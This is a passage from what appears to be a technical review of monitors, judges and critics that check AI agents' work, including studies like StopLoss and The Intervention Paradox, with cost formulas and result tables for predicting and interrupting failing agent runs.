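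When Naik and colleagues replaced their judge with DataPRM, a 4-billion-parameter model that runs code to verify each step, the agent's percentile fell to 54.6 on easier tasks and 23.1 on harder ones, below its scores with no judge. DataPRM is a much smaller model and has no list of criteria, so it's unclear which difference mattered. Still, the result shows that running checks isn't enough to make a judge's feedback useful.

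### Time, money and side effects

AdaPRA's agent waits during each review, which can take up to an hour. On harder tasks, the judge accounts for 75% of the cost of a run. The same money could pay for more attempts without a judge. Naik and colleagues did not test this, but they acknowledge that choosing among more attempts might recover some of the gain.

More frequent reviews take more compute and don't always help. With one attempt at each of the easier tasks, the agent scored 48.4 with no judge, 49.9 with a review every 20 turns, 56.4 with one every 10, and 52.7 with one every 5. The researchers suggest that late feedback is less useful and that frequent reviews interrupt the agent too much.

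A judge with tools can also alter the work it inspects. Running a project's tests may overwrite files, and testing a payment form may make a payment. AdaPRA's judge can read the agent's folder but write only in its own. Shi and colleagues let the judge work in a replayed copy. This protects the original but is useful only if the replay ends in the same state, so they had to drop office tasks whose screens varied between replays. Neither method protects an outside service that the judge can reach, so a developer would need to restrict the judge's permissions there.

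Pausing the agent also prevents the judge from opening a file that the agent is still writing and reporting it as incomplete. This could happen if the judge inspected files in the background, as Pydantic's judge reads transcripts.

### When the check itself is wrong

A check can run correctly and still measure the wrong thing. In AgentRewardBench, the benchmarks' own programs passed only 56% of the runs that experts considered successful. One program required the exact answer "Acadia National Park" and rejected a full sentence that contained it. On WebArena, these programs ranked Qwen2.5-VL above GPT-4o, as the GPT-4o judge had.

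The recorded verdict can also be wrong even when the judge's finding is correct. In one AJ-Bench run, the judge searched for a required file, found that it didn't exist, and wrote that the agent had not created it. The run was still recorded as a pass, possibly because the judge ran out of tokens or the software extracted the wrong part of its answer.

A faulty check does more damage if the judge keeps using it. In a competition to predict the strength of concrete, AdaPRA's judge added a criterion that the agent's predictions should vary at least 80% as much as the true values. For a well-calibrated model, that ratio is

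√(1 − e²/s²),

where e is the model's root-mean-square error and s is the standard deviation of the true values. With e at about 12.1 and s at 16.4, the ratio should be about 0.68, almost exactly what the judge measured. To reach 0.80, the agent would have had to cut its error to about 9.8.

The agent followed the judge's suggestion to give strong samples more weight. The ratio rose from 0.664 to 0.680, but the error also rose, from 12.12 to 12.18. The agent failed the criterion throughout its first two attempts, even though the second reached the 91st percentile, the agent's best result on the task. The judge never withdrew the criterion, and across four sets of runs, judges added 177 criteria and withdrew none.

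Naik and colleagues suggest withdrawing a criterion if the agent repeatedly fails it but the agent's validation score does not drop. A developer could also run each new check on work already known to be sound, as Mohammadi did with the original versions of faulty runs, and discard any check that flags the sound work.

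## StopLoss: predicting failure early enough to stop a run

AdaPRA's judge was expensive, but it improved the agent's work. A judge that only stops failing runs lacks that benefit, so it has to save more money than it costs. *StopLoss* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such judges do, and found that a judge can predict failure fairly well and still cost more than it saves.

The October 2026 study used complete recordings of two coding agents, one based on GPT-5.6 Luna and the other on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents worked on SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 software-repair tasks, and on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, where runs are longer. The researchers replayed each recording and calculated what would have happened if a judge could have stopped the run.

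The judge checked each run after step 5 and every three steps after that. It received the step number and the last three steps, cut to about 1,600 tokens, and estimated the chance that the run would fail. The three GPT-5.6 models judged Luna's runs, and Claude Opus 5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 judged Sonnet's. All six used high reasoning effort.

The alternative was StopLoss, a small monitor that Liang and colleagues trained only to predict failure early enough to stop a run. It averages the scores of five trained copies of Qwen2.5 7B.

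### Training on final results

Hidden tests show only whether a finished run passed or failed, but the monitor has to score runs in progress. So Liang and colleagues use the final result to label each three-step window in the run. If a 12-step run failed, its windows at steps 5, 8 and 12 all get the label "abort". If it passed, the windows at steps 5 and 8 get "continue", and the one at step 12 gets "deliver" because the run is about to end. This produced 61,315 training windows from 4,867 tasks without human labelling.

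The monitor doesn't write an answer. Its failure score is the probability it gives to "abort" as the next word, relative to the other two labels:

s = exp(z_abort) / (exp(z_abort) + exp(z_continue) + exp(z_deliver)),

where each z is the model's raw score for the first token of that label. Because the monitor generates no text, a check costs about $0.00024. The general-purpose judges cost between $0.002 and $0.08 per check.

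These labels are crude because a run that fails at step 40 may have been sound at step 5. In *Monitoring Web Agents Without Internal Signals*, Pan, Shen and colleagues (2026) labelled web agents' runs more precisely. They had a model find, in each failed run, the first serious error that the agent never corrected, and they counted only the steps from that point on as failing. With a stopping threshold of 0.5, monitors trained on final results stopped 87% to 93% of successful runs, while monitors trained on the more precise labels stopped about 28%.

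That comparison probably overstates the problem for StopLoss. Labelling whole runs as failing raises all the scores, which does the most harm when the threshold is fixed at 0.5. Liang and colleagues set their threshold from the scores of successful runs, so the threshold rises when those scores do.

### Setting the stopping threshold

A single score above the threshold ends the run, so Liang and colleagues set the threshold using the highest score from each of 90 successful GPT runs on other tasks. They aimed to stop at most 5% of successful runs, which allows four of the 90, so they put the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores. For StopLoss on Luna's runs, it was 0.876. They set a separate threshold for each judge in the same way, and used 74 successful Sonnet runs to set the thresholds for Sonnet.

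Three of Luna's runs on Verified show how this works:

| Run | What the monitor saw | Highest score reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A SymPy task | Continued investigation of nested sums at step 17 | 0.894 | Stopped correctly, saving $0.225 of the run's $0.306 cost |
| Another SymPy task | Local tests passing and the agent ready to finish | 0.550 | Continued and failed the hidden tests |
| A scikit-learn task | Repeated attempts to recover a stuck terminal at step 20 | 0.955 | Stopped, although the run would have passed |

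The second run had no visible sign of failure in its last steps. The third had an obvious problem, but the agent overcame it.

### Comparing runs that have spent the same amount

Failing runs tend to be longer and more expensive than successful ones, so a monitor could get a good AUC just by giving every late window a high score. To prevent this, Liang and colleagues sort the windows into four groups by how much the run has spent so far, calculate the AUC within each group, and average the results. A baseline that uses only the step number then scores between 0.471 and 0.528, which is close to guessing.

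This correction doesn't remove the effect of task difficulty. A monitor may detect that a task is hard without detecting that this attempt has gone wrong. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) addresses this by comparing successful and failed runs of the same model on the same task. StopLoss can't make that comparison because each agent has only one run per task. The distinction matters if the developer plans to restart stopped runs, since a new attempt at a very hard task will probably fail too.

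### Accuracy and cost

The table shows the results for StopLoss and the six judges. The AUC covers all valid runs, while the other columns cover 425 Verified tasks and 213 Pro tasks not used to set the thresholds. The cost per solved task includes the agent's work and the judging, and the last column compares it with the cost of letting every run finish without a judge.

| Runs | Judge | AUC | Failures stopped | Successes stopped | Cost of judging | Cost per solved task |
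|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified, Luna | StopLoss | 0.622 | 6 of 119 | 3 of 306 | $0.44 | −4.5% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.633 | 24 of 119 | 25 of 306 | $33.20 | +116.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.623 | 29 of 119 | 32 of 306 | $12.90 | +38.6% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.600 | 17 of 119 | 28 of 306 | $4.18 | +8.4% |
| Verified, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.561 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 326 | $0.44 | +0.2% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.747 | 32 of 99 | 14 of 326 | $127.13 | +34.7% |
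| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.602 | 0 of 99 | 3 of 326 | $37.07 | +11.6% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.602 | 3 of 99 | 8 of 326 | $37.97 | +10.3% |
| Pro, Luna | StopLoss | 0.614 | 30 of 69 | 40 of 144 | $0.20 | −24.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.657 | 20 of 69 | 19 of 144 | $15.36 | +59.3% |
| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.651 | 19 of 69 | 30 of 144 | $6.44 | +24.9% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.639 | 10 of 69 | 18 of 144 | $2.03 | 0.0% |
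| Pro, Sonnet | StopLoss | 0.579 | 21 of 106 | 9 of 107 | $0.30 | −30.6% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 0.695 | 33 of 106 | 5 of 107 | $34.59 | −26.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.614 | 16 of 106 | 3 of 107 | $23.98 | −17.2% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.598 | 25 of 106 | 18 of 107 | $19.84 | −29.0% |

On Luna's runs, StopLoss predicted failure about as well as the GPT-5.6 judges did, at a small fraction of the cost. None of them was very accurate. In five of their six tests, the GPT-5.6 judges stopped more successful runs than failing ones.

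Opus 5 was clearly the best predictor, and about 70% of the runs it stopped on Verified would have failed. Using it to stop runs still raised the cost per solved task on Verified by about a third.

StopLoss's 4.5% saving on Verified is fragile. It comes from stopping six failing runs, and it would turn into a loss if the monitor cost about four times as much. StopLoss also did worse on Sonnet's runs, probably because it was trained only on runs from GPT models. On Verified, it never stopped a Sonnet run.

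### The break-even condition

Let g be the share of the agents' costs that stopping avoids, m the cost of judging as a share of the agents' original costs, and r the share of successful runs that the judge stops. Then

(cost per solved task with the judge) / (cost without it) = (1 − g + m) / (1 − r).

The ratio is below 1 only if the savings exceed the cost of judging plus the share of successes lost (g > m + r).

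For Opus 5 on Verified, g is 16.0%, m is 44.9% and r is 4.3%:

(1 − 0.160 + 0.449) / (1 − 0.043) = 1.289 / 0.957 ≈ 1.347

The agent's 425 runs cost about $283 and solved 326 tasks, or $0.87 per solved task. Stopping runs when Opus 5 predicted failure saved about $45 but lost 14 solutions, and the Opus 5 checks cost $127. The total rose to about $365 for 312 solved tasks, or $1.17 each.

If the checks had been free, the same decisions would have lowered the cost per task by 12%. Breaking even would require m to fall to 11.7%, which means the checks would have to cost about a quarter of what they did. This may be possible, because most of the money went on reasoning. An average check on Verified cost almost eight cents, while reading a 1,600-token window with Opus 5 costs less than a cent. Liang and colleagues didn't test lower reasoning effort or less frequent checks.

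Opus 5 did save money on Pro. By the published figures, an average Sonnet run cost roughly $2 there, compared with $0.67 on Verified, and half the runs failed. Each check was also cheaper, at under three cents. A judge is therefore most likely to pay for itself when the agent is expensive and often fails. By contrast, GPT-5.6 Sol's checks on Luna's Verified runs cost $33.20, more than the $28.44 the runs would have cost without a judge.

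### The price of a lost success

The cost per solved task can fall even when a monitor stops many runs that would have succeeded. With Luna on Pro, StopLoss stopped 40 runs that would have succeeded and 30 that would have failed, keeping only 72.2% of the successful runs. Total spending fell by about 45% and the number of solved tasks fell by 28%, so the average cost per solved task went down.

This is a good result for a developer who always has more similar tasks to use the savings on, but a developer who needs these particular tasks done is left without 40 solutions.

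The threshold was supposed to stop only 5% of successful runs, but here it stopped 27.8%. Liang and colleagues suggest that longer runs are partly responsible, because each extra check is another chance to cross the threshold. But the median successful run had 16 steps on Pro and 13 on Verified, so it had only four checks instead of three. Most of the increase probably came from higher scores on the new tasks. A developer should set the threshold using successful runs from the same kind of work, and let some flagged runs finish, to see how many succeed.

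Restarting can recover some of what is lost by stopping a run. *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) stops a coding run that seems likely to fail and starts another attempt, which can reuse the first one's edits. Sending the agent a message instead of stopping the run also keeps its work, but a message can do harm too.

### What a judge with the full history could do

The judges in StopLoss received about 1,600 tokens and no task description, while Pydantic's judge receives up to 20,000 tokens by default, including the user's request. The shorter excerpt didn't show whether the agent was solving the right problem or had already tried the same fix ten steps earlier. The study shows how well these models predict failure from a short excerpt, and a judge with the full history might do much better.

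Reading 20,000 tokens would also add about nine cents to each of Opus 5's checks at list prices. With four or five checks per run, judging would cost slightly more than the average Sonnet run on Verified, unless the provider discounted text the judge had already read.

Two other studies did give prompted judges the whole run so far, and they reached different results. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network to raise an alarm during a run. The network reads a structured record of each step and needs no language model while it is working. They compared it with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which received the task and every step so far. Both had to predict whether the run would fail within the next three steps.

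The scores below are areas under the precision-recall curve, which summarise the precision of a monitor's warnings across all levels of recall. Random guessing gets a score about equal to the share of positive cases.

| Benchmark | Guessing | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | PrefixGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.84 |
| τ²-Bench | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| SkillsBench | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.59 |
| TerminalBench | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.56 |

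The judge did little better than guessing on the last two benchmarks, but the question put it at a disadvantage. To answer correctly, it had to predict both that the run would fail and that it would end within three steps. PrefixGuard had trained on thousands of earlier runs, including other runs of every task in the test, so it could learn when agents usually give up or reach their limit. The judge had no such examples. Huang, Hu and colleagues also tested it on only 200 cases per benchmark.

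Baidya, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *When Evidence is Sparse*, compared language model judges with a small trained monitor more fairly. They asked GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 for the chance that a run would eventually fail, optimised the prompt for each dataset and corrected the probabilities using known results. At its most accurate setting, the best judge correctly predicted the outcome of 78.5% of AppWorld runs, compared with 78.8% for the monitor. On ALFWorld, the judge scored 96.6% and the monitor 94.3%. The monitor did better on two of three sets of conversations and about equally well on the third.

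These results suggest that a prompted judge can predict failure about as well as a trained monitor if it gets the full history and a well-tuned prompt. The trained monitor still balanced accuracy and early warning better on all five datasets. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, each decision also cost 1,103 to 3,749 times as much as one by the trained monitor.

### How early failure becomes visible

A correct forecast saves little if it comes near the end of the run. Baidya and colleagues had three models read complete failed runs and rate how relevant each turn was to the failure. On average, the first highly relevant turn came 63% of the way through AppWorld runs and 69% through ALFWorld runs. Across all five datasets, the range was 59% to 84%.

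At step 5, StopLoss already predicted failure in Luna's runs with an AUC of about 0.64. When it correctly stopped a Luna run on Verified, a median of 64.5% of the run's cost was still to come. But it correctly stopped only eight runs in that analysis, and three of them accounted for two-thirds of the savings.

PrefixGuard's warnings came earlier and more often. When Huang, Hu and colleagues trained it to predict eventual failure and aimed for a 10% false alarm rate, it flagged 66% to 88% of failed runs, depending on the benchmark. On average, 40% to 62% of the run remained when it raised the alarm, counting missed failures as zero. This seems hard to reconcile with Baidya and colleagues' finding that evidence of failure appears late. A likely explanation is that PrefixGuard had learned which tasks usually fail, so it could raise an alarm before the agent made a mistake. Huang, Hu and colleagues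 haven't tested it on new tasks or agents.

Monitors with access to the agent's activations may detect trouble even sooner. In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) used activations to predict failure from the first round of interaction. Developers can't use this method with a closed model because its provider doesn't expose the activations.

The agent can also make the forecast itself. *BAGEN* (2026) stops a run when the agent's own model predicts that it can't finish the task within its budget. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points.

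### Rules that count errors and repetition

Ordinary code can count some useful warning signs. Pan and colleagues calculated 31 measures from each run so far, such as how often the agent had repeated an action or received an error, and combined them in a simple statistical model. When limited to stopping at most 5% of successful runs, this model caught about 23% of failures on each of two web benchmarks. With a 20% limit, it caught 43% and 45%. Asking the language model how confident it was worked much worse, catching 14% and 23% at the 20% limit. The researchers chose the stopping thresholds on the same runs they used for scoring, so these figures are somewhat optimistic.

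*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used seven human-readable rules, which a program selected by searching through combinations of 5,356 simple conditions. One rule applies when at least eight repeated actions have failed in the last 50 steps.

A single match doesn't stop the run. The system keeps an evidence score that starts at 1, and it stops the run if the score reaches 100 at step 50 or later. At each step, it multiplies the score by

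exp(λX) / (1 − p + p·exp(λ)),

where X is 1 if any rule matches and 0 if none does. With the study's values of p = 0.78 and λ ≈ 0.328, a match raises the score by about 6.5% and a step without a match lowers it by about 23%. One step without a match therefore cancels about four matches. Even if a rule matches at every step, the score takes 73 steps to reach 100, so this monitor can stop only long runs.

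Chen, Chen and colleagues tested the rules on 120 runs by a coding agent based on Ministral 3 8B, a small open-weight model. The rules stopped 29 of 98 failing runs and 3 of 22 successful ones (13.6%), and saved 34.5% of the tokens. The checks use no tokens, so the break-even formula gives (1 − 0.345)/(1 − 0.136) ≈ 0.76, or 24% fewer tokens per solved task.

This agent failed 82% of its tasks, so most runs stopped at random would have failed anyway. The system stopped three of the test's 22 successful runs by mistake, but with so few successes, the true rate of such mistakes could be anywhere from about 3% to 35%. In one of the three, the agent had already fixed the file permissions it was asked to change, but two rules kept matching until the system stopped the run at step 73.

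Agents sometimes break a rule and still succeed. Huang, Hu and colleagues checked 359 customer-service runs against five rules, such as cancelling an order only while it is pending. Agents broke at least one rule in 19 of the 94 failed runs and 21 of the 265 successful ones, so stopping every run at its first violation would have ended more successful runs than failed ones.

Neither Pan and colleagues nor Chen, Chen and colleagues compared their rules with a separate prompted judge, so it is unclear which would be more accurate. The rules take much less computation and may also transfer well to new tasks. Pan and colleagues' monitor, which included measures of how consistently the agent chose its actions, predicted failure almost as well on categories of website it had not been trained on as on those it had.

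The main advantage of a prompted judge is that developers can use it before they have collected many finished runs. A developer with a new agent could start with a prompted judge, record its forecasts and the final results, and then train a small monitor on those records. To keep the records unbiased, the developer would have to let every run finish during this period, even those the judge predicts will fail.

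## When warnings from an accurate critic make agents fail more often

Undoing the agent's last action or sending it a warning is a gentler response to a predicted failure than stopping the run. But Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found in *The Intervention Paradox* that intervening in this way lowered one agent's success rate by about 26 percentage points, even though the critic predicted failures with an AUC of 0.94.

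The critic is a small Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on 7,636 steps from runs on HotpotQA and GAIA, labelling each step with the final result of its run. It returns only a probability of failure, with no reason. When that probability exceeds 0.6, the system intervenes in one of two ways:

- **Undo:** it reverses the agent's last action, restores the environment and lets the agent try again.
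- **Warning:** it lets the action stand and tells the agent that the critic "predicts this action may lead to task failure" and that it should reconsider.

The system can intervene up to three times in a run of at most 15 actions. The researchers tested both interventions with the critic's raw probabilities and with calibrated ones, which a correction factor for each agent makes less overconfident. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over repeated runs:

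| Tasks | Agent | No critic | Undo, raw | Undo, calibrated | Warning, raw | Warning, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 53.3 | 54.7 | 51.3 | 49.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 67.3 | 66.7 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 38.0 | 38.5 | 34.7 | 36.7 |
| GAIA | Qwen3-8B | 18.9 | 14.5 | 12.2 | 8.9 | 10.0 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 | 27.8 | 23.3 | 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 12.2 | 14.4 |
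| ALFWorld | Qwen3-8B | 5.8 | 7.9 | 6.9 | 8.6 | 7.8 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 15.8 | 15.0 | 15.3 | 13.4 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 16.6 | 15.8 | 15.3 | 16.5 |

No intervention improved any agent on HotpotQA or GAIA. The study could reliably detect changes as small as about 5 points on HotpotQA, 12 on GAIA (which had only 30 tasks) and 4 on ALFWorld. MiniMax's losses on HotpotQA and GAIA are far larger, and Qwen's losses from warnings on HotpotQA are slightly larger. All the other changes, including every gain, are too small to be sure of.

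### Recoveries and disruptions

An intervention can rescue a run that would have failed (a recovery) or spoil one that would have succeeded (a disruption). Vasudev and colleagues count both by running the agent on the same tasks with and without the critic. For one set of 100 HotpotQA questions, Qwen's results were:

| | Fails with critic | Succeeds with critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Fails alone** | 35 | 7 (recoveries) |
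| **Succeeds alone** | 11 (disruptions) | 47 |

Let p be the agent's failure rate without the critic, r the share of failures that become successes, and d the share of successes that become failures. The success rate then changes by

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Here p is 42%, r is 7/42 or 17%, and d is 11/58 or 19%, so the change is 7% − 11% = −4 points. Setting the expression above zero and solving for p gives the condition for a helpful intervention:

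p > d / (r + d).

For these questions, the threshold is 0.19/(0.17 + 0.19), or 53%. Qwen failed 42% of the time, which is below the threshold, so the critic did harm. With the same r and d, the critic would have helped an agent that failed 60% of the time.

The condition is simple arithmetic and holds for any intervention, so it can't be wrong about the runs that supplied the rates. It becomes a prediction only when someone applies those rates to other tasks, and Vasudev and colleagues' own figures suggest that this is risky. They published rates for HotpotQA and GAIA combined:

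| Agent | r | d | Threshold | Failure rate, HotpotQA | Failure rate, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 25% | 15% | 37% | 30% | 66% |
| Qwen3-8B | 17% | 22% | 56% | 43% | 81% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 12% | 35% | 75% | 36% | 53% |

By these rates, the critic should have helped GLM and Qwen on GAIA, but both did worse in all four settings. The counts behind the rates also conflict with the main results. GLM's 58 recoveries and 13 disruptions would be a clear gain, and MiniMax's 61 recoveries and 62 disruptions would leave its score almost unchanged. The combined rates are therefore unreliable, although the main results don't depend on them.

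### A pilot of 50 tasks

Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring p, r and d on 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic. In their pilot on 50 ALFWorld tasks, Qwen failed 89% of the time without the critic, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was

0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%.

The critic should help because 89% of runs fail without it, which is above the break-even rate of 82%. It spoiled 56% of the runs that would have succeeded, but those were only 10.7% of all runs, and it rescued 12% of the runs that would have failed. The expected change is 0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56, or about +4.7 points, which matches the gain from undoing actions in the pilot.

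The evidence for this is weak. The percentages fit 150 runs, three per task, with 134 failures and 16 successes. The critic would then have turned 16 failures into successes and nine successes into failures. If each of those 25 changes were equally likely to go either way, a net gain at least this large would occur by chance about 11% of the time.

On the full set of 202 tasks, Qwen's success rate without the critic was 5.8%, about half the pilot's 10.7%, and undoing actions raised it by only 1.1 to 2.1 points. Uncalibrated warnings gave the largest gain, 2.8 points, with a p-value of 0.014. That p-value isn't corrected for testing four settings, and the paper's correction would require 0.0125 or lower for the best of the four.

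A pilot this small is more useful for preventing severe harm than for confirming a modest benefit. An effect like MiniMax's on HotpotQA would make the agent fail about 13 more tasks out of 50, which a developer would be unlikely to miss. Vasudev and colleagues also consider preventing such harm the main use of the test.

### Interrupting an answer that was already right

According to Vasudev and colleagues, in every disrupted run the agent alone would have succeeded within its first two steps. This is often possible with HotpotQA questions because the agent may know the answer without searching. The critic then has little to read beyond the question and the answer, and when it intervenes, the agent gets a signal that its correct answer is wrong.

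In one example, the question is which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately gave the right answer, Laurie Metcalf. The critic intervened, so Qwen started searching, and the search triggered another intervention. Qwen ran out of steps without submitting an answer. In another run, three interventions led it to replace a correct year, 1974, with 2004.

Most of MiniMax's collapse on HotpotQA seems to come from runs that never produced an answer. Their share rose from 3.3% without the critic to 46.1% with it. With the critic, 64% to 71% of the runs that did produce an answer were correct, depending on the setting, compared with 66% without it. The answered questions may have been easier, but the critic seems to have done harm mainly by keeping MiniMax from finishing, as Zhuo and Liu's coach did with its agent. Submitting the agent's last proposed answer when its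 steps run out might have avoided much of the loss.

Vasudev and colleagues advise against intervening in the first two steps, which they say recovers 2 to 3 points. This advice may not suit tasks where the agent almost always fails, because an early interruption can do little harm there. When they allowed interventions only late in the run, Qwen's gains on ALFWorld disappeared. Its success rate was 5.8% both with warnings and without the critic, and 4.3% when actions were undone.

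### Thresholds, random interruptions and wording

The researchers also tested whether a different threshold or a simpler rule would work better. These are Qwen's results on HotpotQA when the system undid actions:

| When the system intervened | Tasks completed (%) |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0 |
| At a random 20% of steps | 48.3 |
| At a random 50% of steps | 41.7 |
| At random, as often as the critic | 49.0 |
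| Only after step 5 | 53.0 |
| Critic's probability above 0.6 | 51.0 |
| Critic's probability above 0.7 | 54.0 |

Thresholds from 0.4 to 0.9 all scored below 57%, and 0.7 scored highest. At a threshold of 0.6, the critic did only two points better than random interruptions at the same rate. That gap may be noise, because the same setting scored 54.7% in the main experiment. In the late-only test, Qwen still scored four points below its baseline, which is some evidence against the claim that all the harm comes from the first two steps, but this difference is also within the margin of error.

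Removing the messages had mixed effects. When the system undid actions silently, Qwen's score fell by 1.0 point and GLM's by 2.0. When it left out the warnings, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 52.0%, while GLM's fell from 71.0% to 68.7%. But leaving out a warning amounts to not intervening, because the action stands and the agent receives nothing, so Qwen should have scored about 57%. The five-point shortfall suggests that chance, or some other feature of the setup, could explain much of Qwen's loss in the main experiment.

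The researchers then replaced the generic warning with a longer one that the agent's own model wrote for the situation. Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its baseline, while MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template opens with "STOP", followed by the predicted chance of failure and a request to try a different approach. It contains no diagnosis, because the critic can't identify what is wrong. The advice to change approach was also harmful if the agent's answer was right.

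### A second run instead of an interruption

Suppose the critic could predict failure perfectly, so that it never interrupted a run that would have succeeded. Vasudev and colleagues calculated how well the agents would then do on HotpotQA if the system undid actions. They compared this with running the agent twice and always choosing the better result. The last two columns follow from the gains:

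| Agent | No critic | Perfect interruption | Perfect choice of two runs | Failures rescued by interruption | Failures rescued by a second run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.0 | 64.7 | 68.0 | 18% | 26% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 75.0 | 77.0 | 16% | 23% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 68.0 | 75.0 | 11% | 31% |

For all three agents, starting a fresh run turned more failures into successes than undoing an action did. This is probably because an interrupted agent keeps its earlier conversation, including any misunderstanding, and has fewer steps left.

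A second run costs more, and it may be impossible if the first has already sent an email or made a payment. It also requires choosing between the two results. In a small test on questions where one run had succeeded and the other had failed, the critic chose correctly in 7 of 11 for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen. The perfect-interruption figures apply only to this method of undoing actions, so a more informative message could work better.

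A stopped run can also leave useful work for the next one. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, a monitor of the same size as Vasudev and colleagues' critic stopped coding runs that it predicted would fail. Restarting from scratch raised the success rate only from 66.6% to 66.8%, but restarting with access to the first attempt's edits raised it to 71.8%. The monitor was allowed to stop about a quarter of the runs that would have succeeded, so the restarts also had to make up for those losses.

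Two runs of Qwen without any critic would disagree on about 22 of 100 questions, 11 in each direction, so chance alone could produce the 11 disruptions in the earlier example. The overall change in success rate is still a fair measure, but r and d partly reflect how much the agent varies between runs. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) proposes a better comparison, in which two copies of the agent continue from the same state, one with help and one without.

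### How accurate the critic was in use

Despite its AUC of 0.94, the critic raised many false alarms at the threshold the researchers used. On the 100 questions above, 78 runs had at least three interventions, although Qwen alone would have failed only 42. The critic must therefore have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 runs that would have succeeded, a false alarm rate of at least 62%.

The AUC may also be too high. Vasudev and colleagues calculated it from 1,372 samples drawn from only 21 tasks. Unlike StopLoss's figure, theirs isn't corrected for how far each run had got, so the critic could have scored well by recognising long runs, without being able to tell whether an immediate answer is right.

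A larger critic, with 14 billion parameters and the same training data, did not help. Its AUC was at most 0.927, and it too returned only a number. The study didn't test a prompted judge that reads the run, cites the faulty step and explains which of the user's conditions it breaks. The results are therefore strong evidence against interrupting agents without giving a reason, but weaker evidence about judges that can give one.

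### Learning when an intervention helps

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Calibration Is Not Control* that developers need to know whether intervening would help a run, rather than how likely it is to fail. Two runs can have the same 82% risk of failure, but a stronger model might rescue one of them while nothing could save the other. A developer who has only the risk score has to treat them alike.

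In a test on ALFWorld, runs were replayed to the same point and each option was tried: letting the agent continue, handing the task to an expert, or quitting. When the predicted risk was above 0.7, handing over was best in 46% of cases and quitting in 48%. Calibration could not separate these two groups of cases, because it changes the probabilities but keeps the runs in the same order.

The researchers then trained two otherwise identical monitors, one to predict failure and the other to predict the value of handing over. They measured regret, the average gap between the results of the chosen option and the best one, after subtracting costs. Regret was 0.51 for the first monitor and 0.09 for the second.

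In live runs on 300 new tasks, a controller trained on the results of handing over also did better than one that relied on predicted failure:

| Rule for handing over to GPT-5.4 | Runs handed over | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| When failure seems likely | 48% | 37% |
| When handing over seems worthwhile | 35% | 45% |
| Always | 100% | 40% |

The gain from handing a run to a stronger model may not carry over to messages, which leave the same model in place. In a pilot with eight cases, at most one went better when the same model was prompted to repair its own work than when it was left to continue.

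Li and colleagues studied messages, and their results also favour training on the effect of intervening. Their monitor improved the agents in all 12 combinations of benchmark, agent and timing, by 7.8 points on average, although their best failure detector on AppWorld had an AUC of only 0.73. The monitor learned from the measured effect of a message at each step, so it didn't need to predict failure as well as Vasudev and colleagues' critic. During live runs, it also waited until at least the third step before intervening.

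When Li and colleagues trained the monitor to predict failure instead, Gemma's score on AppWorld fell from 73.4% to 69.3% with messages sent after rolling back a finished run. That was hardly better than its 69.0% without messages. With messages sent during a run, the score fell only from 73.6% to 72.5%. The training target therefore mattered more when the monitor could compare all the steps of a finished run.

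### Training the critic to give useful advice

The quality of the advice can decide whether the same agent gains or loses. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, the agent can ask a critic for help up to three times. The researchers trained a critic with 4 billion parameters by having it write 16 pieces of advice at the same point in a run, letting the agent continue from each, and rewarding the advice that led to success. They compared it with two critics that had only a prompt. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining facts from several supplied passages:

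| Agent | No critic | Prompted Qwen3-4B | Prompted Kimi K3 | Trained Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 21.6 | 23.3 | 29.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3-30B | 28.4 | 34.8 | 36.0 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.6 | 45.3 | 41.1 | 55.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.6 | 34.4 | 30.2 | 51.0 |

The prompted critics helped the two weaker agents and harmed the two stronger ones, as expected from the condition for a helpful intervention. A strong critic did not guarantee good advice, since Kimi K3 did worse with a critic based on the same model. The trained critic helped all four agents, although its training involved only the smallest.

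Some of this gain may come from the critic doing part of the task, because it could also read the supplied passages. When the agents had to search Wikipedia instead, the trained critic raised the three larger agents' scores by only 0.8 to 6.2 points.

The effect of a prompted critic also varied with the task. With Qwen3.8-27B as the agent, Kimi K3's advice raised the success rate on retail customer service from 50.3% to 59.7% but lowered it on airline customer service from 74.4% to 62.5%.

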